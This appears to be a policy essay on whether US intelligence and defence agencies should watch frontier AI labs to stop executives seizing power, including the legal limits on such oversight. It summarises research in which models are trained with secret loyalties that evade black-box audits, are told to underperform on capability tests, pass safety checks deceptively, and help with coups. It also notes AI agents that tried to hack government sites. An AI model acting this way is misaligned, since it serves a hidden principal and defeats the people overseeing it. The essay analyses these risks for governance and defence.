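# National security agencies as guardians against power grabs from inside AI companies

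## What would a power grab from inside an AI company look like?

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2025, several researchers have argued that one person or a small group could use these models in a power grab, that is, to take political power outside lawful procedure. The plotters could be company insiders, meaning executives or employees of a frontier lab with privileged access to its models, code or computing power. They could also be state insiders, meaning political leaders, officials or officers who gain privileged access to frontier AI through a government post.

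One proposed safeguard against company insiders is to have national security agencies watch the labs. The proposal arises mainly in the United States, which has the leading labs and agencies with long experience of vetting defence contractors. But an agency close enough to a lab to catch a plotting executive may also give plotting officials access to the lab's most powerful systems. How serious either danger is depends on how a plot would unfold, and the most detailed account of that comes from Forethought, a research institute that studies the consequences of advanced AI.

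### Why plotters have needed other people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from an old obstacle to seizing a state, which is that even a dictator relies on soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. Tom Davidson explained the military side in August 2025 on the AI risk podcast AXRP (*46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*), following Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a military coup as a contest over expectations. Few soldiers want to fight their own comrades, so most side with whoever they think will win. Plotters therefore seize the radio station, announce that the generals are with them and hope nobody contradicts them. In an established democracy, soldiers expect one another to stand by the constitution, and such attempts are rare.

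Private companies have had even less chance to seize power. Davidson could not think of any arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take over a state. He offered two reasons for this. A manufacturer has no soldiers to operate the weapons, and it would need rival suppliers to join the plot. The corporate coups he knew of involved rich American firms in very poor countries, such as the fruit company in the "banana republic" story. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers. If one or two labs supplied the AI behind most weapons, a lab plotting a coup would have few or no rival suppliers to win over.

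### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three developments that would remove a plotter's need for accomplices. One is an AI workforce loyal only to the leader of the institution that runs it. This could arise without a plot. In one of their illustrations, a lab builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management persuades the company that these would slow the work. The finished system will then follow unethical orders as long as they are legal, which may include an order to build a hidden loyalty into the next model.

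Such an allegiance is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition deliberately built into an AI system to serve a particular person or group. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls the beneficiary the principal and includes company executives and hostile states among the possible principals. It reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and that black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs, fail to detect them. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same work, classifies secret loyalties by how narrow the trigger is and how much the model decides for itself once it acts. They range from a fixed signal that triggers a fixed action to a model that continuously evaluates when and how to help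 its principal. A loyalty that had to survive years of testing and redevelopment would probably be closer to the latter, and so much more sophisticated than a proof of concept.

The remaining element is exclusive access, the use of an AI capability that nobody outside a small group has. It comes partly from internal deployment, which is a lab's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model. Labs already use new models for months before the public sees them, and if AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in capability. Access may also narrow inside the company. As models become more dangerous, a lab has good reason to keep them from most of its staff, while its chief executive can demand unrestricted and unmonitored use on grounds of productivity or legal liability. The few people with access might also hide what the model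 can do, for instance by telling a secretly loyal model to do badly on capability tests.

### From the executive's office to the armed forces

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes a path to power for a company insider that begins with ordinary automation. A chief executive replaces the lab's researchers, team by team, with AI systems that follow the executive's instructions. This makes commercial sense and doesn't need to be hidden, but it removes the people who might have asked about an odd training run or told a journalist about it.

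The executive then orders this workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. In April 2025 that would have taken a lot of technical work by people who could have revealed the plan. An automated workforce could do all of it, including preparing the new model for the company's safety tests. The executive can then have each loyal generation build the same loyalty into the next.

Eventually the lab's systems reach the government. They may advise officials, write software for the armed forces, or design and run drones and robots. Procurement officers will vet what they buy, but by then the loyalty may be several generations old, and the systems may try hard to pass the tests. If the lab is far ahead of its rivals, there may be nobody else with the expertise to check its work. The compromised systems behave normally until the principal gives an order.

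The plotter would not need to control the whole automated force. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out, and Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that a tenth of an automated force might be enough if the rest defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis.

Company insiders might also hack autonomous weapons that the military had already deployed, if they had cyber capabilities that nobody else possessed. This would be easier if one lab's AI had designed most of the weapons and repeated the same flaws. Or insiders might build a force of their own. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine a company that has automated research and manufacturing and owns many factories and robots. When the government tries to break up its monopoly, the chief executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones. Building their own force is the only military route that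 does not depend on the state having automated its forces first. AI could also help in less exotic ways, such as by producing propaganda, devising political strategy or sending false messages inside military networks during a conventional coup.

Davidson acknowledges several ways this could fail. A lab that plants a loyalty today must worry that somebody will invent a better test in five years and run it on a stored copy of the model. Training data also leaves records. A modern military would run hundreds of specialised systems rather than copies of one chatbot, and a plotter would have to keep control of them all while contractors reviewed the designs and security officers looked for Chinese interference. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that an executive who knows a model can conceal its aims should fear that it is concealing some from the executive too. Davidson answered that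 the company might have much better tests than any outsider, and so could trust a model that fooled everyone else. But he accepted that a lab worried about misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, would hesitate to push its systems into the armed forces.

He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, a number he called "very made up". The estimate covers plots by officials as well as by companies. He reasoned roughly that two of the necessary steps might each have a 40 per cent chance, which multiplies to 16 per cent, and he wondered whether adding the two routes should raise the total. The figure is best read as a sign that he takes the danger seriously.

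### What the argument assumes, and where AI stood in late 2026

None of this was possible with the AI of April 2025. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar assume systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. They also assume that a lab could run many copies of these systems. If each copy were as efficient as a human brain, a lab could probably run millions or billions by 2030. Single loyalties and secret loyalties matter for a coup only if governments and militaries deploy AI in important roles, but exclusive access could be dangerous even without such deployment.

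The risk is higher if one lab leads alone, but the paper treats it as serious even with several labs of similar strength. The plotter also doesn't have to solve the problem of making AI do what its makers want. A system with hidden goals of its own might serve a coup faithfully until it could displace the person who ordered it.

By late 2026 AI companies were well into automating their own work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects what the companies have disclosed. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code the company merged as of November. In August about 30,000 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development that month,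 up from less than 1 per cent in February. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. People still set the broad direction of research and approved major training runs and releases, but the companies expect to be able to hand over everything, including those decisions, between 2027 and 2028.

The numbers deserve some caution because the companies chose what to disclose and how to measure it. Apollo is concerned that humans will lose control of AI agents, not that an executive will control them too well. Still, having fewer human reviewers would help an executive tamper with a model unobserved. There is also evidence on hacking. Pistillo and colleagues note that AI agents had already tried to break into government websites and other companies. Those agents were acting outside their developers' control, but the hacking route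 would require the same skills, used under someone's direction. The case for an automated army, or for AI that outplans every human strategist, rests on forecasts.

The forecasts also warn of power grabs from outside AI companies. *AI-Enabled Coups* lists heads of state and military officials as likely plotters alongside the leaders of AI projects, and therefore recommends spreading oversight and access among many bodies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise warns that military power grabs could come from foreign enemies, people at the companies that build the military's systems, or those already in office. A lab's leaders have exclusive access to its AI by default, but must keep secret any loyalty the AI has to them. A president would have to intervene in the labs to get such access, but as commander-in-chief could openly demand loyal military AI.

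### The insider who runs the checks

Most security inside a company depends on senior people being honest, because they grant permissions, decide which alarms deserve attention and tell auditors what they may see. A dishonest chief executive can change the arrangements that a dishonest engineer would have to get past. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar regard senior executives as the most significant threat to a lab's information security, because executives may already have, or may demand, the permissions needed to insert a secret loyalty into a model or to use one without its guardrails.

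Davidson told AXRP how a company's checks could help someone plant a hidden loyalty in a model. The staff who shape the model's character late in training are best placed to plant one, and a different team tests for hidden aims. A plotter would want both teams' help but could manage with one, because anyone who can read the testers' code can train the model to pass their tests. Keeping the teams apart is a sensible defence against a rogue employee but a weak one against the person both teams report to.

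Apollo found that people still make the final decisions. Pistillo and colleagues list those who hold that authority: chief executives, chief scientists, the officers in charge of safety policies, and safety and security committees. Human approval is reassuring if the fear is of AI escaping control, but it protects the public from a power grab only when some of those people can refuse the chief executive and keep their posts. Davidson judges that the heads of these companies face few effective checks in practice. Technical measures such as requiring several people to review all code would help, but a determined leader might remove them. These weaknesses explain the interest in overseers whom the company cannot dismiss.

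### The agencies and the instruments

The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the country's intelligence agencies and advises the president. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gathers intelligence abroad, much of it from human sources. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates federal crimes and leads on domestic counterintelligence, which means detecting and stopping spying, sabotage and similar acts for foreign powers, organisations or persons. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, runs the armed forces and would buy any military AI. Its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most federal background investigations and inspects companies that hold classified information.

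The civilian body closest to the models is the Commerce Department's testing centre. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers, run unclassified evaluations of capabilities relevant to national security, and look for backdoors and covert malicious behaviour, with an emphasis on foreign systems. In autumn 2026, after an executive order required agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

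Intelligence officials gained a more direct role in October 2026, when President Trump announced a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the federal personnel office. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* says the task force will run for 120 days, which officials may extend, and that its work includes reviewing how AI companies report breaches and hacks.

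Bodies like these could watch a lab through security clearances, embedded officials and classified reporting. A personnel clearance is a government finding that a person may be given classified information, and a facility clearance is a finding that a company may hold it, with conditions on the company's management and security. An embedded official is a government employee, or someone the government has approved, stationed in a company with continuing access to its work. Classified reporting is a duty or arrangement to give the government information that only cleared recipients may see. In the scenario described above, clearance investigators would examine the chief executive as a person, perhaps years before any plot. An embedded official might notice the unexplained training run. The government would learn of the run through classified reporting only if somebody in the company knew about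 it and wrote it down.

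## Why give the task to national security agencies rather than a civilian regulator?

A civilian regulator could also investigate a lab's staff, station inspectors in its offices and demand confidential reports. The case for giving this work to intelligence, counterintelligence or defence bodies rests on four claims: they can keep secrets, they have long experience of dangerous insiders, they can force a company to stop, and a chief executive cannot dismiss them. Each claim is a reason to prefer these agencies only if a civilian body could not do the same. Most of the people calling for a state role were thinking of Chinese spies, which also matters when judging their arguments.

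### Theft, runaway AI and ambitious executives

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed, made the best-known early argument for state control. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running the effort to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The labs would merge into it more or less voluntarily, perhaps under contracts like those the Defense Department has with Boeing, and the core researchers would move to a secure site. He thought Chinese spying was reason enough, because a private company probably couldn't keep out a determined intelligence service on its own. He also worried that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to "literally coup the US government", and that an unvetted employee could go rogue without anyone noticing.

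He proposed putting the technology under the government's chain of command, which goes much further than monitoring a private lab. He thought regulation would be too slow for a crisis that changed every week, though he wasn't confident that a government project would cope either. By late 2026 the labs were still private companies and dealt with the government mostly through voluntary agreements.

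Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security, also begin with China. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), they conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. They draw on interviews with more than 100 people, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and lab researchers, but most of these sources are anonymous, so readers cannot check the conclusion.

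Harris and Harris do devote a chapter to ambitious leaders. One researcher told them that the group with access to OpenAI's most advanced work might eventually shrink to a single executive. They worry just as much about a political appointee who oversees a national project and ends up with more power than any leader in history. But they give the NSA the job of improving the labs' software and network security. Against ambitious leaders, they recommend that several people approve major decisions, that overseers talk directly to researchers, and that staff have whistleblower protection and a duty to report problems. Someone would also have to check the integrity of the people in the chain of command, but Harris and Harris do not say who should do this.

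*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has the government step in for similar reasons. China steals an advanced model, and the White House responds by adding military and intelligence personnel to the leading lab's security team. Later the public learns that a newer model may be misaligned, and the prospect of runaway AI leads the government to place officials on an oversight committee with the company's leaders.

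The research organisation RAND has worked mainly on protecting labs from attackers. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to design options for AI. The most demanding option would require developers of high-risk models to adopt standards against "theft, misuse, or compromise", including attacks by foreign states. These standards are meant to make the company more secure, and the company's own leaders would implement them.

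*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) comes closest to addressing the threat from company insiders. It leaves aside foreign theft and covers two dangers of internal deployment: AI that escapes human control, and people who gather power unnoticed. In one example, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model and gradually use it for their own ends. Outsiders might not notice, because a lab can become far more capable without buying chips or building data centres, the signs they usually watch, if AI makes its software much better.

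Stix and colleagues propose a board that would decide whether a lab may use a new model internally, who may use it and for what. The company could appoint independent experts to the board. Once models matter to national security, the members could come from government agencies instead, and the board might require staff to pass background checks and obtain security clearances. If the board remained private, an agency could still receive its information and veto some decisions. Stix and colleagues also recommend "coup evaluations", which test whether a model is able and inclined to help someone seize power. They don't say which agencies should be involved. Their recommendations are addressed to companies, so the executive in the example would have to agree to the oversight.

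Few proposals are mainly meant to stop an executive from seizing power. Apollo's paper treats that threat as one of its two main subjects, Aschenbrenner and the Harrises add it to an argument based on espionage, and RAND's options barely address it. None of them gives an intelligence or counterintelligence agency the specific job of catching an executive who is plotting to seize power. The argument for doing so has to rest on what these agencies are generally good at.

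### Can only these agencies keep secrets?

An overseer would need to handle secrets. Companies don't want rivals to learn what an unreleased model can do, and the government may not want foreign states to learn it. Some tests also require classified information, for instance about nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that agencies such as the NSA hold intelligence on attackers and know how to run highly secure facilities. Some of what they know is too sensitive to share with a company.

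But civilian bodies handle secrets too. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, and CSET suggests that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre or its export control bureau could receive sensitive reports from labs and pass them to whoever needs them. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical specialists in federal offices, explains that a 2026 executive order made the Treasury a joint leader of a classified benchmark of how well models can hack. Six months earlier, hardly anyone had thought of the Treasury as an AI agency. A civilian regulator would have to pay for cleared staff and secure premises, but it wouldn't need to be an intelligence agency.

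Secrecy also helps a plotter with exclusive access to a model, because outsiders don't know who can use it. CSET wants the public to know who has access to frontier capabilities, especially in hacking and military strategy, because these could help individuals consolidate power. Stix and colleagues would give the public only an outline of a lab's safeguards, for fear of encouraging a race, and reserve the details for government. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a detail. A lab could publish how many people may use its strongest model, and who authorised them, without revealing how to build it. An intelligence agency would probably be more reluctant than a civilian regulator to publish this information.

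### Are they good at finding dangerous insiders?

American agencies have spent decades looking for spies among their own staff and in defence firms, while the labs are new to this work. Harris and Harris say serious vetting would involve detailed questions about relatives and travel, independent checks of the answers, continuous monitoring of communications, and inspection of personal phones and laptops. They found that the labs' culture was hostile to most of this. Researchers recommend their friends for jobs, and news of unreleased models spreads quickly through social circles.

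Yet Harris and Harris also report that the government's ordinary process for granting a Top Secret clearance is poor. National security and intelligence professionals told them it is slow and ignores a lot of available information, such as dark web material, phone number analysis, advertising location data and public information. It may not even use everything that other parts of the government already hold. An expert on background checks said that a criminal record in one county can go unnoticed once a person moves elsewhere. Harris and Harris want private firms to help build a better process, and an executive order to connect its results to access. Their criticism rests on interviews with people who know the system, and it weakens any argument that assumes the agencies are already good at vetting people.

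Another problem is that almost all the warning signs for investigators that Harris and Harris discuss concern foreign pressure: family or money in China, or a relative whose medical care depends on the Chinese authorities. A chief executive who wants power for himself may have no such ties. His plan may also look like ordinary ambition until it is well advanced, since every lab is trying to replace researchers with AI.

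Finding a secret loyalty requires examining the model as well as the person. Horizon describes the NSA as having some of the deepest technical cyber talent in government, and the NSA's AI Security Center works with the Commerce Department's centre on testing. That experience would help with finding an intruder or reconstructing who changed a piece of code, but detecting a hidden disposition in a trained model is a different and much newer problem. Kwon and colleagues reported that black-box audits miss even simple secret loyalties, and there is no public evidence that an intelligence agency has a better method. Skill at watching a company from outside would also be of little use if, as Stix and colleagues expect, the most important changes happen in software. Whoever does the job will need access to the lab's records, models and researchers.

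The researchers may be the most useful of these. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs try to crack down on technical staff they suspect of talking to the government. Dozens of people on both sides complained that officials hear mainly from company policy teams. CSET proposes a secure line on which employees could warn a government body when a company breaks its commitments or threatens national security. It names the same two Commerce bodies as possible recipients, so a civilian regulator could run this too.

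### Can they stop a company?

The role that intelligence and defence agencies gained in 2026 depends largely on companies' cooperation. After the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed officials, the White House issued the executive order and a companion memorandum on national security. According to Horizon, the order has the NSA's director use the classified hacking benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose whether to share these models before release. The memorandum tells the NSA to form partnerships with willing companies, which could include help with vetting staff and securing data centres. An executive who didn't want to be watched could decline to take part. The benchmark also measures only what a model can do to computer systems, so it can't be used to find out who gives the model its orders.

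Intelligence agencies have limited legal authority over domestic companies, and Harris and Harris say that, constitutionally, they do not spy on American firms. Law enforcement is different, since the FBI investigates computer intrusions.

Civilian bodies can have real power to compel companies. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to a specific frontier model, though that kind of rule doesn't restrict an American executive using the model in the United States. The RAND option goes much further. Mitch and colleagues imagine Congress creating an AI Safety and Security Institute within the Commerce Department. Developers would register high-risk models, assess them and submit a security plan for approval. Officials would inspect the premises, run their own simulated attacks and receive quarterly risk reports, and employees who blew the whistle would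 have legal protection. If a company failed to comply, the institute could order corrections, impose rising penalties, publicize the failure or suspend operations.

Mitch and colleagues rate this option highest for security and likely compliance, and worst for the burden on industry. They give the lowest security rating to self-regulation and voluntary collaboration, in which agencies would share intelligence and offer labs government vetting and simulated attacks. These ratings are judgements drawn from interviews and other industries, and the low score reflects the lack of compulsion more than any failing of the agencies. Still, the comparison suggests that a body's powers matter more than whether it belongs to the security establishment. RAND's civilian institute could stop a lab, which the NSA could not do under the 2026 arrangements.

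Speed is a better argument for the security agencies. A corrective plan followed by graduated penalties suits a careless company, but a plot might succeed before the regulator had finished those steps. Aschenbrenner made the same objection to regulation in general. A regulator facing this threat would need the power to suspend a lab's work immediately, and police or soldiers to enforce the order if the lab refused, though it wouldn't have to employ them itself. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments and companies prepare emergency plans that set out who may do what and where to intervene, with a chosen agency holding the plan. A civilian agency could hold such a plan and call on others for force, provided that everyone had agreed on the procedure beforehand.

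### Who can dismiss the overseer?

Private checks on a chief executive have a poor record. Aschenbrenner said the labs' special governance structures collapsed when first tested, and Stix and colleagues cite the fate of OpenAI's previous board as a warning that an outside board's strength depends on its protection from being overruled or disbanded. Outside evaluators have the same weakness. The Associated Press (2026) noted in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* that Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms but can limit what those firms see or forgo their evaluations.

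Government officials are better placed to oversee an AI company than people the company appoints or pays. But this is as true of officials at the Commerce Department as of those at the NSA, so it isn't a reason to choose the NSA. And if access depends on a voluntary agreement, the company can end the oversight by ending the agreement, whichever agency signed it.

Defence bodies have another conflict of interest. The Defense Department is the main buyer of military technology, and the 2026 memorandum requires it to change its procurement rules to adopt frontier models faster. A department that badly wants a lab's product may hesitate to accuse the lab's leaders or interrupt supply. Stix and colleagues see some value in such mutual dependence, since a lab might show the government more in return for energy supplies or protection of its data centres, but the dependence also gives officials a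 reason to keep the lab happy.

### The civilian body that exists

CAISI, America's civilian evaluator, looks weak compared with the institute that RAND imagines. Its agreements with the frontier developers are voluntary, and it has no power to demand a model, enter a lab or stop a training run. Its tests cover fields such as hacking and biology, and it has tested foreign models such as DeepSeek's V4. It comes closest to looking for secret loyalties when it searches for backdoors, but that search concentrates on foreign systems.

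The 2026 directives gave the centre little more. According to Horizon, the executive order only requires other agencies to consult the centre's parent institute on the hacking benchmark and the voluntary scheme for sharing models, and the memorandum doesn't mention the Commerce Department at all. Some reports suggested that testing might move to the NSA. OpenAI and others in the industry argued that a civilian agency should keep it, and OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI has a stake in who inspects it, but this request is at least some evidence that it isn't hoping for a weak inspector.

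By November the centre was struggling. It receives $10 million a year, the Associated Press reported. The director it hired in April was fired within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

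Critics of the new reporting line fear that officials will alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think the centre might gain influence and money by being closer to the president. The administration has also put intelligence and defence officials in charge of its new Super Intelligence Force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, argues that this treats the safety of AI models as a national security matter for executive discretion and secrecy, and neglects consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

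### Weak by nature, or for want of money and powers?

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISSI's, according to Associated Press figures. So a government can fund a civilian evaluator if it wants one, even in a country with a much smaller AI industry. But despite its larger budget, the institute is not a regulator. Like CAISSI, it depends on companies to let it test their models, and it cannot order a lab to stop. More money would let CAISSI hire more specialists and run more tests, but a company executive could still refuse to give it access.

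Mitch and colleagues found that successful security regimes need capable leadership and institutions, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. CAISSI's model tests give it part of what it needs to verify compliance, but it has very little of the rest. Congress could supply most of what is missing through funding and legislation. A security mission also doesn't protect an agency from neglect. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian government networks and received central tasks under the 2026 order, had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director when Horizon described it.

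Some of the weakness is in the science of evaluating AI, and would affect any overseer. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older tests look only at the final result. An agent may book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way, and testers will miss it unless they examine every step. They would have the same problem with an agent that secretly passed information to its principal while doing its assigned work.

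Civilian agencies other than CAISSI could also provide oversight. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, urged the administration in its recommendations for the AI Action Plan to require antitrust enforcers at the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to prevent power over AI from concentrating in a few companies. Antitrust enforcement wouldn't reveal a secret loyalty, but it addresses the risk of a single lab getting far ahead of its rivals, which would make a plot easier.

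A civilian regulator would inherently lack only a few capabilities. It wouldn't collect foreign intelligence, so it might not learn that a hostile state was paying an executive. It would also need others to carry out deep background investigations and to use force. These are good reasons for the security agencies to help a regulator, but not sufficient reasons to put those agencies in charge.

The more practical difficulty is that a new regulator would take time to set up. RAND's institute would require an act of Congress, and CSET expects that comprehensive legislation may be years away. The NSA and the FBI already have staff, secure buildings and budgets. If labs hand over most of their own work to AI by 2028, as they expect, even a well-designed regulator could arrive too late, so people who take that timetable seriously have some reason to start with existing agencies. They would also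 need to add a duty on companies to cooperate, because the agencies' resources would be of little use if an executive could refuse.

Legislation might also have to specify whom the overseer answers to. Congress could require CAISSI to publish its findings and to report to congressional committees as well as the president, which would make informal access to the White House less important. Those duties would be harder to impose on an intelligence agency, because its work is mostly secret and its leaders already serve the president directly.

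## Could these agencies lawfully investigate an American executive with no foreign ties?

The FBI could investigate such an executive, but as a police force rather than a counterintelligence agency. The CIA and the NSA mostly could not. American law lets intelligence agencies look for foreign spies in secret, before anyone has committed a crime. A citizen acting for himself is mainly a matter for police, prosecutors and courts, which need evidence of a crime before they can use their strongest powers. An executive might make a lot of progress towards a power grab before any such evidence existed.

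### The foreign element in counterintelligence law

The National Security Act of 1947 created the modern intelligence system, and its definitions appear in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code, 2023 Edition* (2023). They define counterintelligence as gathering information and acting to protect against spying, sabotage, assassination and other intelligence activities "by or on behalf of" foreign governments, organisations or persons, or against international terrorism. Counterintelligence therefore covers an American engineer who copies a model for China, but not an American executive who keeps the same model for himself.

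The same law has a broader term, "national intelligence", which covers information from inside or outside the country on any matter bearing on national or homeland security. Information about a plot in a frontier lab could qualify. But the definition mainly determines what the Director of National Intelligence may coordinate and share among agencies. The authority to spy on a citizen has to come from other laws and orders, most of which require a foreign connection.

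Congress also kept the CIA out of domestic policing. Its director "shall have no police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions" (Justia, *2020 US Code*, 2020). The Rockefeller Commission, a presidential panel that reviewed the agency's activities inside the United States in the 1970s, concluded in its *Legal Analysis* that everything the CIA does must relate in some way to foreign intelligence.

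*Executive Order 12333*, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and President George W. Bush amended heavily in 2008, sets more detailed rules. It protects "United States persons", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and most companies incorporated in the country, so both the executive and the lab qualify. Part 2 lets intelligence agencies collect, keep or share information about such persons only under procedures the attorney general has approved. They may gather public information, information people give willingly, foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. They may also keep evidence of a crime they come across by accident. But agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about a US person's domestic activities.

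The order sets stricter rules for techniques such as wiretaps and secret searches. If the police would need a warrant to use a technique, the attorney general must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Even then, as The Daily Signal's *What Guides the US Intelligence Community* (2016) notes, agencies must use the least intrusive feasible technique.

A president can amend this order without Congress to let the agencies do more against domestic plotters, but he couldn't remove the statutory limits on the CIA or the constitutional limits on searches. Recent presidents haven't tried to extend the agencies' role in AI to purely domestic plots, at least in their published directives. President Biden's directive, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), mentions insider threats, but as a method that foreign competitors have used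 to take American research. According to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), President Trump likewise told agencies in a June 2026 memorandum to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries.

### The Keith decision

In 1972 the Supreme Court decided whether a president could wiretap Americans without a warrant to protect the country from a domestic threat. The case is *United States v. United States District Court*, but lawyers usually call it *Keith*, after the trial judge, Damon Keith. Prosecutors had charged three people with conspiring to destroy government property, and one of them with bombing a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Without a judge's review, the attorney general had approved wiretaps that picked up that defendant's conversations.

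The government argued that the president's duty to protect the state gave him the power to order electronic surveillance without a judge's approval. It also claimed that judges lacked the expertise to assess security threats, and that telling them about an investigation risked leaks. No justice voted for the government. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the Court, held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, requires a judge's approval before officials use electronic surveillance in a domestic security case. He reasoned that officials responsible for an investigation are badly placed to judge its limits, and that "domestic security" is vague enough for them to use against political dissent. He added that judges already handled difficult and secret matters and could handle these cases too.

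The decision did not cover foreign powers or their agents. Congress later created a special court for those cases in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The court can approve surveillance of an American only if it finds probable cause that the person is an agent of a foreign power, so it couldn't approve a wiretap on an executive acting only for himself.

Powell also suggested that Congress might adopt somewhat looser standards for domestic security surveillance than for ordinary crime, but Congress has never done so. Investigators who want to listen to the executive's calls therefore need an ordinary criminal wiretap order, based on probable cause to believe that someone is committing one of a list of serious crimes. *Keith* does not restrict less intrusive methods, so officials can still read the executive's public statements or talk to an employee who wants to help.

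### What the FBI may do before it has proof

The FBI is both an intelligence agency and a police force. Foreign ties matter when it acts as an intelligence agency. The 2008 Attorney General's Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations define threats to national security as international terrorism, spying and sabotage for foreign interests, foreign computer intrusions, and other matters that the attorney general may add consistent with Executive Order 12333. As a police force, the FBI can investigate any federal crime that isn't another agency's exclusive responsibility, whether or not the suspect has foreign ties.

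The guidelines divide investigations by how much evidence agents have. An assessment requires an authorised purpose, such as preventing a federal crime, but no particular facts that point to a suspect. Agents may search public and government records, interview people, watch someone in public and recruit informants. A preliminary investigation requires information or an allegation that a crime or security threat may exist, and agents may then use most other methods. A full investigation requires specific facts that reasonably indicate such a crime or threat. Agents may then ask a judge for search warrants and wiretaps, which require probable cause.

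Civil liberties groups think the lowest level is far too permissive. In Common Dreams' *Marking One Year of NSPM-7, Rights Advocates Call On Congress*, Chip Gibbons of Defending Rights and Dissent warns that agents can investigate people without a factual reason to suspect them and can send an informant into their group. The guidelines do forbid agents to monitor Americans solely because of their political speech or other lawful exercise of their rights, but Gibbons fears that this protection is weak when the White House tells agents which views to worry about. NSPM-7, a 2025 presidential memorandum on left-wing political violence, directed the FBI's terrorism task forces towards groups with certain opinions. *How a little-known Trump directive reshaped the government's counterterrorism approach* (Haas, 2026) describes the memorandum as the framework for investigations and prosecutions.

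The FBI doesn't need a foreign connection to investigate domestic terrorism, so in practice the government has considerable latitude to investigate Americans. But domestic terrorism involves crimes that are dangerous to human life, and an executive might hope to take power without committing any such crime.

### One case, agency by agency

Suppose the chief executive of a frontier lab is a US citizen with no foreign contacts. His company has finished a model that is much better at political strategy and persuasion than anything on the market. He tells the board that the model needs more safety testing, and limits access to himself and two aides. He then uses it to plan how to place his allies in important government posts and weaken the politicians most likely to resist him. An engineer notices how much computing power the three are using.

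The CIA could do almost nothing. If one of its sources abroad mentioned the executive, the agency could pass the information to the FBI, but it couldn't investigate him in the United States.

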